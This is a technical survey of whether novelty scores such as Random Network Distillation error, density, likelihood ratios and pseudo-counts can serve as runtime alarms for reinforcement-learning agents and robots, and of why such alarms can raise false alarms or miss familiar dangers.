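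For detection, a plot of the bonus during one episode is more interesting than the scores. In that episode the agent crossed 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. Burda and colleagues matched many of the spikes in the bonus to events in the game. The agent lost a life at four of them, narrowly escaped an enemy at eight, and got past a difficult obstacle or picked up an object at others. The largest spike came when the agent reached the torch, and smaller ones marked rare events it had experienced several times before.

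Most of the labelled spikes involve danger, which is why the bonus looked promising as a detector. But the largest spike marks a success, so an alarm with its threshold just below that spike would have stopped the agent as it succeeded. The plot also covers only one episode, and it doesn't show how many dangerous moments produced no spike or whether any spike came early enough for the agent to avoid losing a life.

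Burda and colleagues also noticed that once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, dangerous states in this game also tended to be novel. But an agent that keeps jumping over the skull also trains its predictor on those states, so an alarm that reused the predictor would give them lower scores.

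### What to freeze in an alarm

During exploration, RND keeps the target network fixed but trains the predictor. It also keeps updating the whitening statistics from the agent's observations and the divisor that scales the bonus from recent bonuses. A deployment alarm needs all of these to stay fixed, because otherwise its threshold would correspond to different levels of novelty over time.

The whitening statistics are the easiest to overlook. If a pixel with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 drops to 60 when the lights fail, its whitened value is −4, well outside the normal range. But if the running mean keeps adapting, it drifts towards 60 and the whitened value returns to about 0. The networks then receive what looks like ordinary input, and the alarm stops while the room is still dark. When the lights come back on, the normal value of 100 becomes +4, and the alarm may sound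 in a familiar room. An average over the whole of training hardly moves, but one weighted towards recent observations can follow the change within minutes or seconds.

Image classifiers provide an analogy. Many contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values using a mean and variance that normally stay fixed after training. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), Nado, Padhy and colleagues instead recalculated them for each batch of test images. With corrupted images, this brought the internal values back towards their training range, and the classifiers became more accurate. Removing the shift helps a classifier, but it could hide the signal an alarm relies on. The analogy has limits, because Nado and colleagues also cite work by Song and colleagues in which the same technique made generative models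 better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

Running statistics of the score itself cause a similar problem. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, uses RND as a bonus for robots that keep learning on the job. The method subtracts a running mean from the prediction error and divides by a running standard deviation, so it measures novelty "against the recent past". That suits exploration, where the bonus should shrink as states become familiar, but an alarm that used this score would stop flagging unusual states once they had become common. If errors normally average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of 2 scores 5 at first, but after a long enough run of such errors the running mean rises to 2 and the score falls to 0.

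The starting values also matter. Yardımcı replayed 900 stored episodes with a bonus designed to add up, over each episode, to about a tenth of the reward for one success. The bonus settled at 0.08 to 0.09 of that reward when the statistics were initialised from the first batch of data, but averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward when they started with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An alarm that reset its statistics to such defaults whenever the robot was switched on could be badly miscalibrated for some time.

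Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, describe a partial remedy. They standardise each score using only earlier steps, then cap it before adding it to the running statistics, so that a burst of novel states cannot widen the scale used to detect it. A lasting change still becomes normal quickly, because their averages cover only about a hundred samples, or about seven steps in each of 14 parallel environments. Their threshold also marks roughly the most novel tenth of recent states, so an alarm based on it would go off on about one step in ten even if nothing unusual happened. They use the score to decide how much random noise to add to a robot's actions during training, and they say it is "not a frozen detector".

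An alarm with a fixed threshold can use the raw prediction error without any score statistics. It still needs whitening statistics, frozen at the values the predictor was using at the end of its training. If someone recalculates them on new data but keeps the old predictor, the networks receive familiar observations in an unfamiliar form, and the prediction error on those observations may rise.

The predictor must stop learning, or each visit to a dangerous state will lower that state's score. FIPER, a method for predicting robot failures described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, trains a new predictor on a few successful runs instead of reusing the one from exploration. The new predictor takes the policy's internal representation of each observation as input, rather than raw pixels. It needs its own threshold because the range of RND scores varies from one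 trained predictor to another.

Standard software does not freeze these statistics by default. In Gymnasium, a widely used reinforcement-learning library, the observation normaliser updates its mean and variance at every step unless the user turns updating off (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.vector.stateful_observation*). The reward normaliser has the same switch (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.vector.stateful_reward*). PyTorch advises users of its TorchRL library to replace the adapting normaliser with a static copy when they run a trained model. An engineer who deploys the training code unchanged may therefore end up with an alarm that slowly adapts to the conditions it was meant to detect.

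## The view that prediction error is a sound measure of uncertainty

An RND score is one network's error in copying the outputs of another, random network. Some researchers argue that this error is a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty (what an agent doesn't know), even though the copied outputs have no meaning. They have proved that, on average over random target networks, the error is at least as large as the uncertainty that exact Bayesian reasoning would leave. They have also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, it matches the variance of an ensemble up to a constant factor.

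### Uncertainty about an unknown function

The proofs rely on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The function's value at each input follows a bell curve, and the values at each pair of inputs have a covariance, which describes how closely they vary together. A rule called the kernel sets the covariances. Most kernels give nearby inputs a high covariance, which favours smooth functions. The distribution before any observations is called the prior. Observing the function at a few inputs rules out the functions that don't fit, and the distribution over the rest is called the posterior.

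Suppose every value has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and let s be the correlation between the values at two inputs. If an observer learns that the value at the first input is y, the posterior at the second input has

mean = s × y and variance = 1 − s²

An observation removes most of the uncertainty at similar inputs but very little at dissimilar ones. When the similarity s is 0.9, the variance falls from 1 to 0.19, but when s is 0.1, it falls only to 0.99.

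The strongest point in RND's favour is that the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel depends on where the observations are but not on their values. An engineer may want to know how uncertain an agent should be about an unknown function, such as the reward it can earn from each state. If that function could have come from the prior, any other function from the same prior, observed at the same states, has the same posterior variance and can stand in for it. A random network can be the stand-in, because a very wide network with random weights behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process. The engineer can calculate the stand-in's true value at any state, and so can measure the prediction error there without waiting to see whether the agent succeeds.

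The idea predates RND. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) trains an ensemble in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data, so the members agree where there are data and tend to disagree elsewhere. The paper proves that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, training this way on noisy copies of the data produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. For neural networks, it relies on analogy with the linear case and on experiments.

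The fixed random part matters most when the agent has found no rewards. A plain ensemble would then train only on zeros, and every member might learn to predict zero for all states. Their agreement would look like certainty, even about states the agent has never visited. Giving each member a different random network makes such agreement unlikely.

RND corresponds to the case where every training label is zero. Each trainable network is then trained to output the negative of its random partner's output at the training states, and the prediction error is what remains when the two outputs are added. Burda and colleagues therefore interpret the RND error as uncertainty in predicting "the constant zero function", with each output of the network acting as one member of an ensemble.

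### Why the error doesn't understate the variance

Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, went beyond the analogy and proved a bound. Suppose the predictor has trained on the target's outputs at some set of states, and consider a new state x. Many functions from the prior match the target at the training states but differ at x. The predictor has seen only the outputs they share, so it cannot tell which of them is the target, and it must give the same answer, h, for all of them. Averaged over those functions, its squared error is

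expected error = posterior variance + (posterior mean − h)²

This is the usual rule that a random variable's mean squared distance from a fixed number equals its variance plus the squared distance from that number to its mean. A square cannot be negative, so the expected error is never less than the posterior variance. If the posterior at x has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.16, a predictor that outputs 0.3 has an expected error of 0.16, the lowest possible. An output of 0.5 raises the expected error to 0.20, and an output of 0 raises it to 0.25.

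The bound holds however the predictor arrives at h, even if the predictor is too small or its training stopped early. The only requirement is that the predictor learns about the target solely from the target's outputs at the training states.

The result also strengthens Burda and colleagues' reply to the objection that a powerful enough optimiser might copy the target everywhere. The bound shows that no training procedure can do this reliably while the posterior variance is above zero, because a predictor that matches one possible target at x must miss others. It could still match a particular target by luck.

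An alarm can miss unsafe novelty if its score understates uncertainty, so a conservative score errs in the safer direction. But the bound applies to an average over random targets, and a deployed alarm may have only one target. Under the equations of Zanger and colleagues for infinitely wide networks, about a quarter of random single-output targets give a new state less than a tenth of its expected score. With K outputs, the average squared error typically differs from its expected value by a fraction √(2/K), or about 6% for 512 outputs. An alarm therefore needs a target with many outputs, or several targets.

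A predictor that learned nothing would also satisfy the bound, because its error would be high everywhere. An alarm based on that error would go off all the time. Ciosek and colleagues rule out this case by also proving concentration, which means that the uncertainty estimate converges to zero as data accumulate.

Concentration depends on training. The predictor must keep fitting the target on the training set as the set grows. Its outputs must stay within bounds, and it must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. This last condition helps extend a good fit from the training states to their neighbours. Suppose the error is zero at a training state and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.1, the error is at most 0.2, so the score, its square, is at most 0.04. At a distance of 0.01, the score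 is at most 0.0004. As the training set grows, the nearest training state to a new state from the same distribution tends to get closer, but a state far outside that distribution gains no close neighbours, so its score need not fall.

The two results don't guarantee that the score ranks states correctly after finite training, because the extra term in the equation can be larger for a familiar state than for an unfamiliar one. Suppose a familiar state has a posterior variance of 0.05 and an extra term of 0.20, while an unfamiliar state has a variance of 0.20 and an extra term of 0.02. Their expected scores are 0.25 and 0.22. Neither score understates the variance, but any threshold low enough to flag the unfamiliar state also flags the familiar one.

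*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) identifies two ways RND bonuses can be inconsistent in practice too. At the start of training, the bonuses differ between states even though the agent has no reason yet to prefer any of them. At the end, they don't match the distribution of the data, which makes it hard to tell frequently visited states from rarer ones.

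### A detection test on photographs

Ciosek and colleagues also tested whether the score can detect unfamiliar images. They trained on four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and checked whether the score separated images of those classes from images of the other six and from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. This test is closer to how an alarm would be used than the digit experiment of Burda and colleagues, because the same trained networks score both familiar and unfamiliar images.

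They compared the method with deep ensembles, which train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and usually treat disagreement among the copies as uncertainty. They report that the random target networks outperformed the ensembles.

In this test, the classifier gets every unfamiliar image wrong, because it was trained on four classes and can't correctly label a picture from a fifth. But a robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen may still work well. Good results on this test therefore support the claim that the score detects unfamiliar inputs, but they can't show how often it would interrupt an agent that was working well.

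### The equivalence with deep ensembles

Ciosek and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected error. Zanger and colleagues calculate the error's exact distribution for infinitely wide networks. They start from their equation for the final error, which is the initial error minus a weighted sum of the initial errors at the training states.

Two kernels determine the result. The first describes how an untrained network's outputs at two inputs vary together across random starting weights. The second, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), describes how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. The first kernel governs the initial errors, and the NTK sets the weights in the sum.

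The calculation is short for a single training state x₁ and a new state x. Assume for simplicity that the two kernels are equal, with a value of 1 for each state paired with itself and s for the two states paired with each other. The target and the predictor start as independent random networks, each with an output variance of 1. Their difference, the initial error, has a variance of 2 at each state and a covariance of 2s between the two states. After training,

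final error at x = initial error at x − s × initial error at x₁

Its mean is zero, so the expected squared error equals its variance:

2 + 2s² − 4s² = 2(1 − s²)

Half of this is 1 − s², exactly the posterior variance of the Gaussian process. At s = 0.9 the expected score is 0.38, and half of it is 0.19. (The earlier example with a weight of 0.9 gave a score of only 0.01 because it set both initial errors to 1. In random networks the two errors usually differ, so training at x₁ removes less of the error at x.)

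The factor of one half arises because RND compares two random networks, whereas each member of a deep ensemble starts as a single random network. An ensemble trained on real labels at x₁ would have a variance of 1 − s² at x, whatever the labels. More generally, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the mean squared error of an RND model with K outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks, so one RND model with ten outputs provides the same kind of estimate as eleven separately trained networks. The corollary that first states this equality omits the one half, but its proof divides by two and a later theorem includes the factor. The factor doesn't affect how states rank, but a threshold taken from an ensemble would have to be doubled for RND.

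Ensemble variance is not always the Bayesian posterior variance, because the two kernels generally differ. Let t be the weight that the NTK gives to the training state, while s still describes how the untrained outputs correlate. Half the expected error at x is then

(1 − s²) + (t − s)²

Half the expected error is again the posterior variance plus a square, as in the bound of Ciosek and colleagues. If s = 0.6 and t = 0.9, the posterior variance is 0.64 and half the expected error is 0.73. Ordinary RND and deep ensembles both overstate the variance by the same amount in this case.

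Zanger and colleagues remove the discrepancy by changing the target. They take the gradient of the predictor's initial output, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. They drop the last layer's part and multiply the rest by a fresh set of random numbers to get the new target. The target's covariance equals the NTK without the last layer's contribution, and the covariance of the predictor's initial output adds that contribution. The initial errors then have the NTK as their covariance, so the final errors have exactly the variance of the Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network with the NTK as its prior kernel. This version needs no factor of one half. Each output's error is also a random sample from the posterior minus the posterior mean, so adding it to an estimate of the mean gives one plausible value of the unknown function.

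Experiments tested the theory on small two-layer networks, using 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. They compared the variance across 512 separate networks with the errors of a single RND model with 512 outputs. The discrepancy fell sharply as the layers grew wider, and the trend was already present at widths used in practice. The results support the mathematics, but the training data were far smaller and simpler than a set of millions of camera images.

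### How far real alarms meet the conditions

The equivalence assumes infinite width, a fixed dataset, and training in infinitely small steps that each use the whole dataset. How far it holds for networks of ordinary width is an open question, according to Zanger and colleagues.

The bound of Ciosek and colleagues is less sensitive to network width. The equation behind it holds for any random function with finite variance, so the expected error for a narrow target network is still at least as large as its posterior variance. But that posterior no longer comes from a Gaussian process and usually has no simple formula. An engineer would know that the score is on average at least as large as the variance, but wouldn't know the variance itself.

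Exploration breaks the assumption of a fixed dataset, because the agent keeps collecting new data while the predictor trains and the policy changes. An alarm can come closer to meeting this assumption if an engineer trains a fresh predictor on a chosen set of states after the policy is finished, instead of reusing the predictor from exploration.

The equivalence also describes a predictor trained to zero error at every training state, so a state visited once scores the same as a state visited a thousand times. The theory supports treating a high score as a sign that the agent has no data nearby, but it doesn't support using the score to count visits.

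### The guarantee depends on the prior

A posterior variance can be right for its prior and still be far too small for the real world. Suppose the target is a random straight line, f(x) = ax + b, and the predictor also fits straight lines. Two training points, say at x = 1 and x = 2, determine a and b, so the predictor matches the target exactly and the score is zero everywhere, even at x = 1,000,000. The bound still holds, because under a prior that allows only straight lines, two exact observations leave no uncertainty.

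Now suppose the function that matters is x². Its values at the two training points are 1 and 4, and the line through them is 3x − 2. At x = 10 the line gives 28 and the true value is 100, but the score is still zero.

Every random target network has a prior, just as a straight-line target does, although nobody would build an alarm on a straight line. If the network's kernel gives two states a correlation of 0.99, observing one leaves a variance of only about 0.02 at the other. That is reasonable for a quantity that changes smoothly, but some outcomes change abruptly. A robot's grip may hold on a damp glass and fail on a slightly wetter one, in which case the low score on the wetter glass is misleading.

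*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) argues against using posterior variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, mainly because the variance can be low where a misspecified model is wrong. A model is misspecified when the true function isn't among those it can represent. The paper fits such a model, a Gaussian process, to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function lies well outside the range the process predicts. A second Gaussian process, fitted after five more observations, has almost no posterior variance anywhere, so a learner guided by that variance would have no reason to explore the gap.

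In RND, the designer can choose a predictor capable of matching the random target, as Burda and colleagues point out. This removes the mismatch between the predictor and the target, but not the misspecification that Lahlou and colleagues describe, which is a mismatch between the model and the real function.

"DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" proposes estimating excess risk, which is how far a model's expected error exceeds the lowest error that any model could achieve. A second model learns to predict the first model's errors, and the method subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise where one is available. The second model can use measures of novelty, such as density and variance estimates, as inputs. But the method also needs examples of real errors, which for a deployed agent means observing outcomes, possibly including failures. RND was appealing as an alarm partly because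 it doesn't need this data.

More data may not help a misspecified model. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) gives the example of a car at a fork in the road, where both left and right are correct. A model that assumes a single bell curve predicts the average of the two and steers between the lanes. Estimating that model's epistemic uncertainty cannot reveal the danger. An RND alarm would probably miss it too if the training data contained many such forks, because the predictor would have learned to match the target network's output on them.

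Even with a suitable prior, learning the random function would differ from learning the policy. The predictor receives the target's correct output at every training state, but the agent never receives the correct action and learns only from the results of the actions it tried. If the agent has entered a room a thousand times and died there every time, the predictor has a thousand correct examples from that room. The score there is then close to zero, even though the policy still has no way to survive.

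Osband and colleagues make a related criticism of bonuses based on state density. In their example, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. If all the features are zero, the expected reward is zero whatever the weights are, so the agent has nothing to learn from trying the action. A density model would still give the action a large bonus if the agent had only tried actions far from it. RND shares this weakness because its random target doesn't depend on the task. Osband and colleagues instead attach random networks to estimates of each action's value and train those estimates on the rewards the agent receives. The ensemble's disagreement is therefore about the value of actions rather than the familiarity of the state.

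## The view that novelty is the wrong thing to measure

Critics of novelty alarms argue that even with a perfect novelty score, an alarm would flag some harmless new situations and miss some dangerous familiar ones. Some add that density, a widely used measure of novelty, doesn't consistently identify unfamiliar situations.

### Four cases

A situation can be new or familiar, and the agent can handle it safely or not. The table shows the four combinations for a warehouse robot that learned to carry boxes in one building.

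| Situation | Example | Correct response | Response of a perfect novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and safe | Someone has painted the floor blue, and the robot drives as well as before | Silence | Alarm |
| New and unsafe | Oil has spilled on the floor, and the robot cannot brake | Alarm | Alarm |
| Familiar and safe | The robot drives down an aisle it has used a thousand times | Silence | Silence |
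| Familiar and unsafe | The robot takes a corner where it often hit the shelves in training and never learned to slow down | Alarm | Silence |

The novelty alarm stops the robot on the painted floor, where it would have driven safely, but does not go off when the robot approaches the shelves. Measuring novelty more accurately would not help, because the alarm already correctly identifies which situations are new.

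*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitors for image classifiers should detect inputs outside the model's scope, meaning the set of inputs it handles correctly, rather than novel inputs. The scope depends on the model as well as on its training data. Suppose two robots were trained in the same building and only one learned to slow down at the corner. Only the other robot needs an alarm there, but a perfect novelty alarm would treat them identically. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, likewise calls out-of-distribution detection "at best, a rough proxy" for a model's errors.

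The proxy is rougher for some changes than for others. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 and measured a classifier's accuracy, which was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% after mild brightening and 37.9% after strong brightening. If a monitor received 1,000 originals and 1,000 mildly brightened photographs and flagged all the brightened ones and no others, 804 of its 1,000 flags would be false alarms, because the classifier gets those photographs right. It would also miss the classifier's 63 errors on the originals. With strong brightening, only 379 of the flags would be false alarms. It's also unclear how bright a photograph must be before it counts as out-of-distribution.

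Guérin and colleagues then tested six monitors on 27 OOD datasets, with two classifiers each. They found that comparing monitors by how well they detected OOD images did not identify the one that detected errors best.

The argument is stronger for agents than for classifiers. A classifier always mislabels an object from a class outside its training, so flagging such objects causes no false alarms, but a robot may carry an unfamiliar object well, and flagging it would then be a false alarm. Agents also make more errors on familiar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even a classifier's training set often contains images it gets wrong, and an agent that learns by trial and error gathers many failures during training.

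### A robot arm that drops boxes

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection affects the safety of reinforcement-learning systems. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 test episodes. Then they froze the policy and ran 100 episodes with each of five changes to the task. They counted an episode as unsafe if the arm dropped the box onto the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 centimetres.

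They also worked out how early an alarm would have to sound by replaying each unsafe episode and stopping the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. Any later alarm counted as a miss.

The table gives the results for PEDM, a prediction-based detector, which caught the most drops.

| Change | Successful episodes | Episodes with a drop | Drops that stopping could prevent | Share of drops PEDM flagged in time | Share of episodes without a drop that PEDM flagged |
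|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving at constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

All 500 episodes were new to the agent, but 302 of them ended without a drop. A perfect novelty alarm would have sounded in all 500, so about 60% of its alarms would have been false. At the rates in the table, PEDM could have prevented about 122 of the 198 drops, but it would also have interrupted about 227 of the 302 harmless episodes.

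Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with a detector based on the distance to the nearest training state and one that predicts several steps ahead. All three did well on the usual measure of OOD detection, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 for telling changed episodes from unchanged ones. They did much worse at detecting drops. Averaged over the five changes, they caught only 52% to 65% of drops in time, and they also flagged 81% to 85% of the episodes without a drop.

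Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific". The heavy box shows that detection can also lack sensitivity. The arm's observations don't include the box's weight, so the change becomes apparent only once the arm interacts with the box.

Some of the false alarms may come from the threshold rather than from benign novelty. Haider and colleagues set it so that 1% of normal steps would exceed it. If steps were independent, about 40% of normal 50-step episodes would trigger an alarm. The figures for prevented drops are indirect, because they come from replaying episodes rather than from running each detector with a fallback controller. The three detectors also did not include an exploration bonus.

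### Density depends on the coordinates

The four-case argument grants that a score can identify what is new. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question this for scores based on density. They start from the principle that describing the same situations in different coordinates, with no loss of information, should not change which of them are anomalies. Density breaks this principle because it is probability per unit of length, area or volume, and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others. In one dimension, if z = f(x),

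density at z = density at x / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the slope of f, which measures how much it stretches the region around x.

Take a standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, so a density threshold can easily flag the second point. Now replace each x with its cumulative probability, the chance of drawing a smaller value. The point x = 0 becomes 0.5, and x = 4 becomes 0.99997. The slope of this function at any x is simply the density at x, so the new densities are

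0.399/0.399 = 1 and 0.00013/0.00013 = 1

Every point now has a density of 1, so no threshold can separate them. No information has been lost, since each new value corresponds to exactly one x.

Other functions can reverse the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any densities, as long as they vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum.

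An ordinary choice of sensor can have a similar effect. Suppose a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle was spread evenly between 0.1 and 10 metres in training. A range finder that reports the distance d gives the same density, about 0.1, everywhere. A stereo camera measures a quantity proportional to 1/d, and the density of 1/d is about 0.001 at 0.1 metres and about 10 at 10 metres. A density alarm would flag close obstacles as rare if it used the camera's measurements, but not if it used the range finder's.

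Converting the data to a standard distribution doesn't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any two points in two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This affects scores like the one in FAIL-Detect, a robot monitor that turns observations into bell-shaped noise and measures their distance from the centre. Two such transformations could both produce perfect bell-shaped noise but place different observations near the centre.

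The objection doesn't apply in the same way to discrete states, because renaming a state leaves its probability unchanged. The density models used for pseudo-counts in Atari games assign probabilities to frames with discrete pixel values, so they avoid the strict version of the problem. But someone still has to decide which states count as the same, for example by reducing a frame to eight shades of grey. Le Lan and Dinh note that such decisions can also change which inputs look improbable.

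### High likelihoods for foreign images

Researchers had already found that density could fail badly on real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. They then measured the likelihood, or density, that the model assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They expected lower likelihoods than for CIFAR-10 images because the training data contained no house numbers.

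A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2^3300 times as high. The result also held for variational autoencoders and for PixelCNN, the network that Ostrovski and colleagues used for pseudo-counts. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

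An explanation also had to account for the fact that models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate images resembling house numbers. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out that a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. If 99.9% of the probability is spread over an interval of length 1, the density there is about 1. If the other 0.1% is squeezed into an interval of length 0.0001, the density there is 10, but only about one sample in a thousand falls there. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simpler images, which vary in fewer ways, can occupy such compressed regions. Their detector therefore accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model allows many directions of variation around it. It matched or outperformed the best earlier detectors built on the same kinds of model.

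A better density model doesn't necessarily make a better detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, fitted a mixture of bell curves to an image classifier's internal features and found that detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse.

### Likelihood ratios

One reply is to compare two densities. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) applies a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any given false-positive rate, the test that misses the fewest anomalies is the one that thresholds the ratio

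density of x among anomalies / density of x among normal data

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the density among anomalies matters. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density among normal data, 0.054, so a density alarm gives them the same score. The ratio of anomaly density to normal density is e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. The point at 2 is probably an anomaly (if anomalies and normal data are equally common), and the point at −2 is almost certainly normal.

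Nobody knows in advance how the anomalies will be distributed, so Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a substitute. They train a second model on copies of the training data with some values, typically 10% to 20%, replaced at random. This destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves general properties such as the amount of plain background, so the ratio of the two models' likelihoods depends mostly on the patterns. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

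The gain was smaller in a more realistic test, in which Ren and colleagues tried to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria discovered after those in the training data. The AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. They also tuned the second model using other OOD data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, although they report that simulated anomalies can be used instead. An alarm built this way would depend on the tuning anomalies resembling the ones the agent meets.

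A likelihood ratio doesn't improve anomaly detection if its second term has little to do with anomalies. Mittag and colleagues compared the likelihood of each change of state with that of the reverse change, and this detected anomalies no better than the forward likelihood alone.

### Typicality tests

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) keeps a single density but flags values that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. For example, a standard normal distribution in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d from the centre, or about 55 when d is 3,072. The typicality test averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if this average is too far from the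 average on the training data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, every batch of ten, and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed when the likelihoods of two datasets overlapped. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letter images, but 5% of batches of new clothing images.

Having to collect batches seriously limits the test's use as a deployment alarm. Collecting ten frames uses up much of the 10 to 20 steps of warning that Haider and colleagues' robot arm needed. Consecutive frames are also very similar, but the test assumes independent inputs. Because typicality still depends on density, Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies to the test too. After the change to cumulative probabilities, every point has a density of 1, so every batch looks perfectly typical.

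### Why prediction gain can escape the objection

Pseudo-counts have a better answer to the change-of-coordinates objection, because prediction gain is the logarithm of a ratio:

PG = ln(ρ′/ρ)

Changing the coordinates divides the densities before and after the update, ρ and ρ′, by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose one more observation doubles the density at x = 4, from 0.00013 to 0.00026. In the cumulative coordinates, the density there rises from 1 to 2. The prediction gain (PG) is ln 2 in both cases, and the approximate pseudo-count, 1/(e^PG − 1), is 1 in both. Le Lan and Dinh cite the exploration measure of Bellemare and colleagues as one that a change of coordinates does not affect.

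The exact pseudo-count formula doesn't have this property for continuous states. It includes the factor 1 − ρ′, which only makes sense if ρ′ is a probability, because a density can exceed 1. In the cumulative coordinates, the formula would give a pseudo-count of −1.

The cancellation also requires the engineer to carry both the model and its update over to the new coordinates. Fitting a new model there can change the gain. For example, a kernel density estimate might use bumps that extend 0.1 to either side of each stored point. In the original coordinates, a bump at x = 4 covers only the values from 3.9 to 4.1. In the cumulative coordinates, a bump of the same width extends down to about x = 1.3, so observing 4 would also make much more ordinary values look familiar.

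The failures on foreign images don't necessarily carry over to pseudo-counts either, because Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihoods, and a model could assign a high likelihood to a house number and still learn a lot from it. But even if pseudo-counts measured familiarity perfectly, a monitor that used them would still stop the warehouse robot on the painted floor and fail to stop it from driving into the shelves.

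### When there are no failures to learn from

The practical reply to the four-case argument is that novelty may be the only signal available. An alarm that predicts failure directly needs examples of failure, which may be expensive, dangerous or impossible to collect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that developers cannot anticipate every event an agent will meet, and that reinforcement learning has no labelled correct answers to check the agent's actions against.

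Guérin and colleagues partly accept this. They too assume the monitor's designers have no examples of unsafe inputs, and they note that monitors for novelty and for errors are built the same way, by describing the training data and rejecting whatever doesn't fit. Their main recommendation is therefore about testing. Designers can still use a novelty score, but they should judge it by the errors it catches.

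A simulator can supply failures, but only of kinds its designers have thought of. Li and colleagues illustrate the risk with a classifier that learned to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for anything else, which was trained on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An alarm trained on known failures could miss a new kind of failure in the same way.

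Uncertainty about the model's own parameters isn't a reliable substitute for novelty either. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty disappears as a classifier gets more training data, even though unfamiliar images still exist. When they gave a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks more examples of those three classes, it became worse at detecting images of anything else.

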